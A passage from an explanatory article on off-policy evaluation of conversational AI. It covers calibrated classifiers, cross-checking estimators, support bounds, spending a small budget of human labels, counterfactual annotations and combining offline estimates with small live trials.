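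Most of this improvement came from comparisons between tiers, where F1 rose from 3.0% to 97.1%. In an earlier batch, the classifier alone got the direction wrong in all 22 such comparisons, and the errors returned when the tier was removed from the formula. For models in the same tier, F1 rose only from 63.0% to 66.7%, and the gain ranged from 0 to 11.1 points when whole experiments were resampled. Developers comparing two versions of similar ability therefore gained little from the formula.

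On a separate set of 157 comparisons, the calibrated classifier had an F1 of 72.4%, while five other evaluators that teams at Meta were already using scored between 0% and 46.7%. Li and colleagues also tried continuing the conversations with a simulated user. Three extra turns raised F1 from 68.2% to 81.9% on the comparisons used to design the method, but on a broader set the gain was 6.6 points, with a range from −6.7 to 23.7.

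An estimate can be checked by recomputing it with methods that have different weaknesses. Importance sampling has high variance, fitted Q evaluation extrapolates to unfamiliar replies, and simulation depends on realistic users. If their estimates differ by more than their uncertainty intervals allow, at least one assumption has failed. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the methods may share an encoder or a reward model. When the encoder represented solved and unsolved support cases the same way, reweighting and a fitted model gave the same wrong answer.

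Developers should repeat the estimate with another encoder and another referee. Small differences in a referee's accuracy between two policies can reverse a result. In an example from *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, a Spotify paper (Schultzberg, 2026), a new version produces good replies 2 percentage points more often than the old one. If the referee is 3 points less likely to recognise a good reply from the new version, the new version appears 0.25 points worse.

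Evaluators can also compute the estimate separately for different groups of users, because an average can hide harm to some of them, as the health-coaching estimates suggested. It is best to choose the groups in advance, since about one 95% interval in 20 will miss the true value by chance.

**Refuse an estimate without support.** Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *CANDOR*, note that if a hospital has never prescribed a drug, no method can reliably evaluate a policy that recommends it from that hospital's records. Developers can still report a range. If a share $u$ of the target policy's conversations would include a reply with no support in the log, and returns lie between 0 and 1, then

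$$L \le V(\pi) \le L + u ,$$

where $L$ is the contribution of the remaining conversations. In the example where the assistant always asked a question, $L$ is 0.10 and $u$ is 0.8. For free text, someone must decide how similar a logged reply has to be to count as support, and the range depends on that decision.

### Spending a small budget of human labels

If developers can collect only a few ratings, they should concentrate them on the conversations with the most weight in the estimate. Suppose the system asked a question in 800 of 1,000 logged one-turn conversations and answered immediately in the other 200, and the target policy reverses these proportions. A random sample of 100 conversations would include about 80 questions and 20 immediate answers. Rating 20 questions and 80 immediate answers instead reduces the standard error of the correction to the reward model's estimate by about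 45%, if the model's errors vary equally for both kinds of reply and the calculation accounts for the uneven sampling.

Experts can also predict the reward that a reply other than the logged one would have earned. Tang and Wiens (2023), in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, introduced a way to add these predictions, called counterfactual annotations, to importance sampling. They tested it with simulated annotations and recommend paying for real ones only after a policy has passed every check on existing data.

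Annotations can be wrong, so it matters where they enter the calculation. CANDOR uses them only to train the prediction model in a doubly robust estimator, and uses only observed rewards to correct that model. Suppose annotations lead the model to predict 1.0 for immediate answers, when the logged mean is 0.9, and the correct 0.5 for questions. With the original log of 80 questions and 20 immediate answers, the prediction for the target policy is 0.90 and the correction is

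$$\frac{20 \times 4 \times (0.9 - 1.0)}{100} = -0.08 ,$$

which gives the right value of 0.82. If the log contained no immediate answers, nothing would correct the 0.90. Annotations can thus reduce the variance where coverage is thin, but where coverage is absent the estimate is only as good as the annotator.

Mandyam and colleagues tested the method on a simulated activity coach, a sepsis simulator and hospital records of potassium treatment. For the hospital records, OpenAI's o1 predicted each patient's potassium level after a different dose. With 100 such annotations, CANDOR's estimator had the lowest error of those compared.

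*APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues, 2025) used five language models to annotate potassium and sodium doses. Its estimator used only the prediction model, without CANDOR's correction. When the logged patients had received low doses and the target policy gave high ones, the annotations reduced the typical error by up to 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium. When the target policy was nearly the same as the one behind the logged doses, there was little error to remove. The benefit levelled off after about 700 annotations for potassium and 500 for sodium, around when all doses had become about equally common in the data. The researchers suggest using this balance to decide when to stop annotating, but the doses can be balanced even if the annotations are inaccurate.

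Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*, ask which annotations to buy and from whom, using CANDOR's estimator. Suppose the log contains $n$ examples of an action in a certain situation, with reward variance $\sigma^2$. An annotator has average bias $b$ and extra variance $\Delta$. Leaving aside effects on other actions, a first annotation does no harm if

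$$b^2 \le \bigl(1-\mu(a \mid s)\bigr)\Bigl(\frac{n+1}{n}\,\sigma^2 - \Delta\Bigr) .$$

With $\mu(a \mid s) = 0.2$, $n = 4$, $\sigma^2 = 0.09$ and $\Delta = 0.01$, an annotation can help even if the annotator's bias is as large as 0.29. Further annotations keep helping only if the bias is at most 0.10, because bias does not average out as noise does. An annotator with a bias of 0.20 is therefore worth consulting about once. With 100 logged examples instead of four, the 0.10 limit falls to 0.02.

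The method searches for the best allocation across all situations, actions and annotators. In a synthetic clinical task with four artificial annotators, it reduced the mean squared error by 20.58% compared with no annotations. The second test simulated a task with 100 types of situation and ten types of problem from 6.1 million interactions on ASSISTments, an online maths tutoring system. Three language models predicted how quickly students would respond, and the method reduced the error by 10.77%. A simple rule that repeatedly bought the annotation with the most benefit per unit of cost reduced it by 10.62%, almost as much.

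These figures assume that developers know each annotator's bias and variance. When the researchers estimated them from a pilot, the reductions were 19.13% and 8.47%. The 8.47% reduction is about what 9% more evaluation data would give. The pilot also used 20 real rewards for every combination of situation and action, or 20,000 in the education task. A developer whose log has poor coverage would not have these rewards.

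None of these studies used conversations. PERRY handles sequences of decisions, but its tests covered inventory, sepsis, a simulated robot and hospital records. CANDOR, APRIL and the budgeting method of Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues evaluate single decisions. Predicting a patient's potassium level three hours after a known dose is much easier than predicting how a customer would have reacted to a different question and how the conversation would have continued.

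### Adding a small live trial

Offline estimates can help decide which policies deserve a live trial. In *SCOPE-RL* (2023), a software library for offline evaluation, the top $k$ policies go on to live tests. A live test needs about 1,000 conversations per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between success rates near 80%. Testing ten candidates against the deployed policy would therefore take about 11,000 conversations, while testing a shortlist of three would take about 4,000.

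Developers can also combine the offline and live results for a shortlisted policy, weighting each by the inverse of its squared typical error. Suppose the offline estimate is 0.82 and such estimates have differed from past live results by about 0.10, with no consistent direction. In 100 live conversations, the policy succeeds 70% of the time, with a standard error of 0.046. The combined estimate is 0.72. The offline estimate counts for about as much as 21 live conversations, however large the log is. Calculating its weight from its bootstrap error instead of its past record would usually give it too much weight. The offline estimate for the policy ranked first among many is also likely to be too high, so the live result is the safer guide to that policy's actual value.

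With enough past trials, developers can learn which offline results need a live test. Schultzberg derives a rule for this from pairs of offline and live effects of earlier changes. In an illustration where the true offline and live effects have a correlation of 0.77 and the accepted risk is 10%, developers release changes that improve the offline score by at least 2.94 points and drop those that lower it by at least 3.02. The other 80% of changes still go to a live test. The correlation has to come from comparable changes. In 183 real tests of news headlines, a language model's clarity ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in clicks, and under the rule every headline needed a live test.

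A trial can also improve the next estimate. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues use the conversations from each live test of a policy to train the next one. If developers vary the replies at random and record their probabilities, the new log will cover more policies. They also need to test a few randomly chosen policies that the offline ranking would have rejected or released without a trial. Otherwise, as Schultzberg points out, they get no live results for those decisions and may not notice if the ranking stops working.
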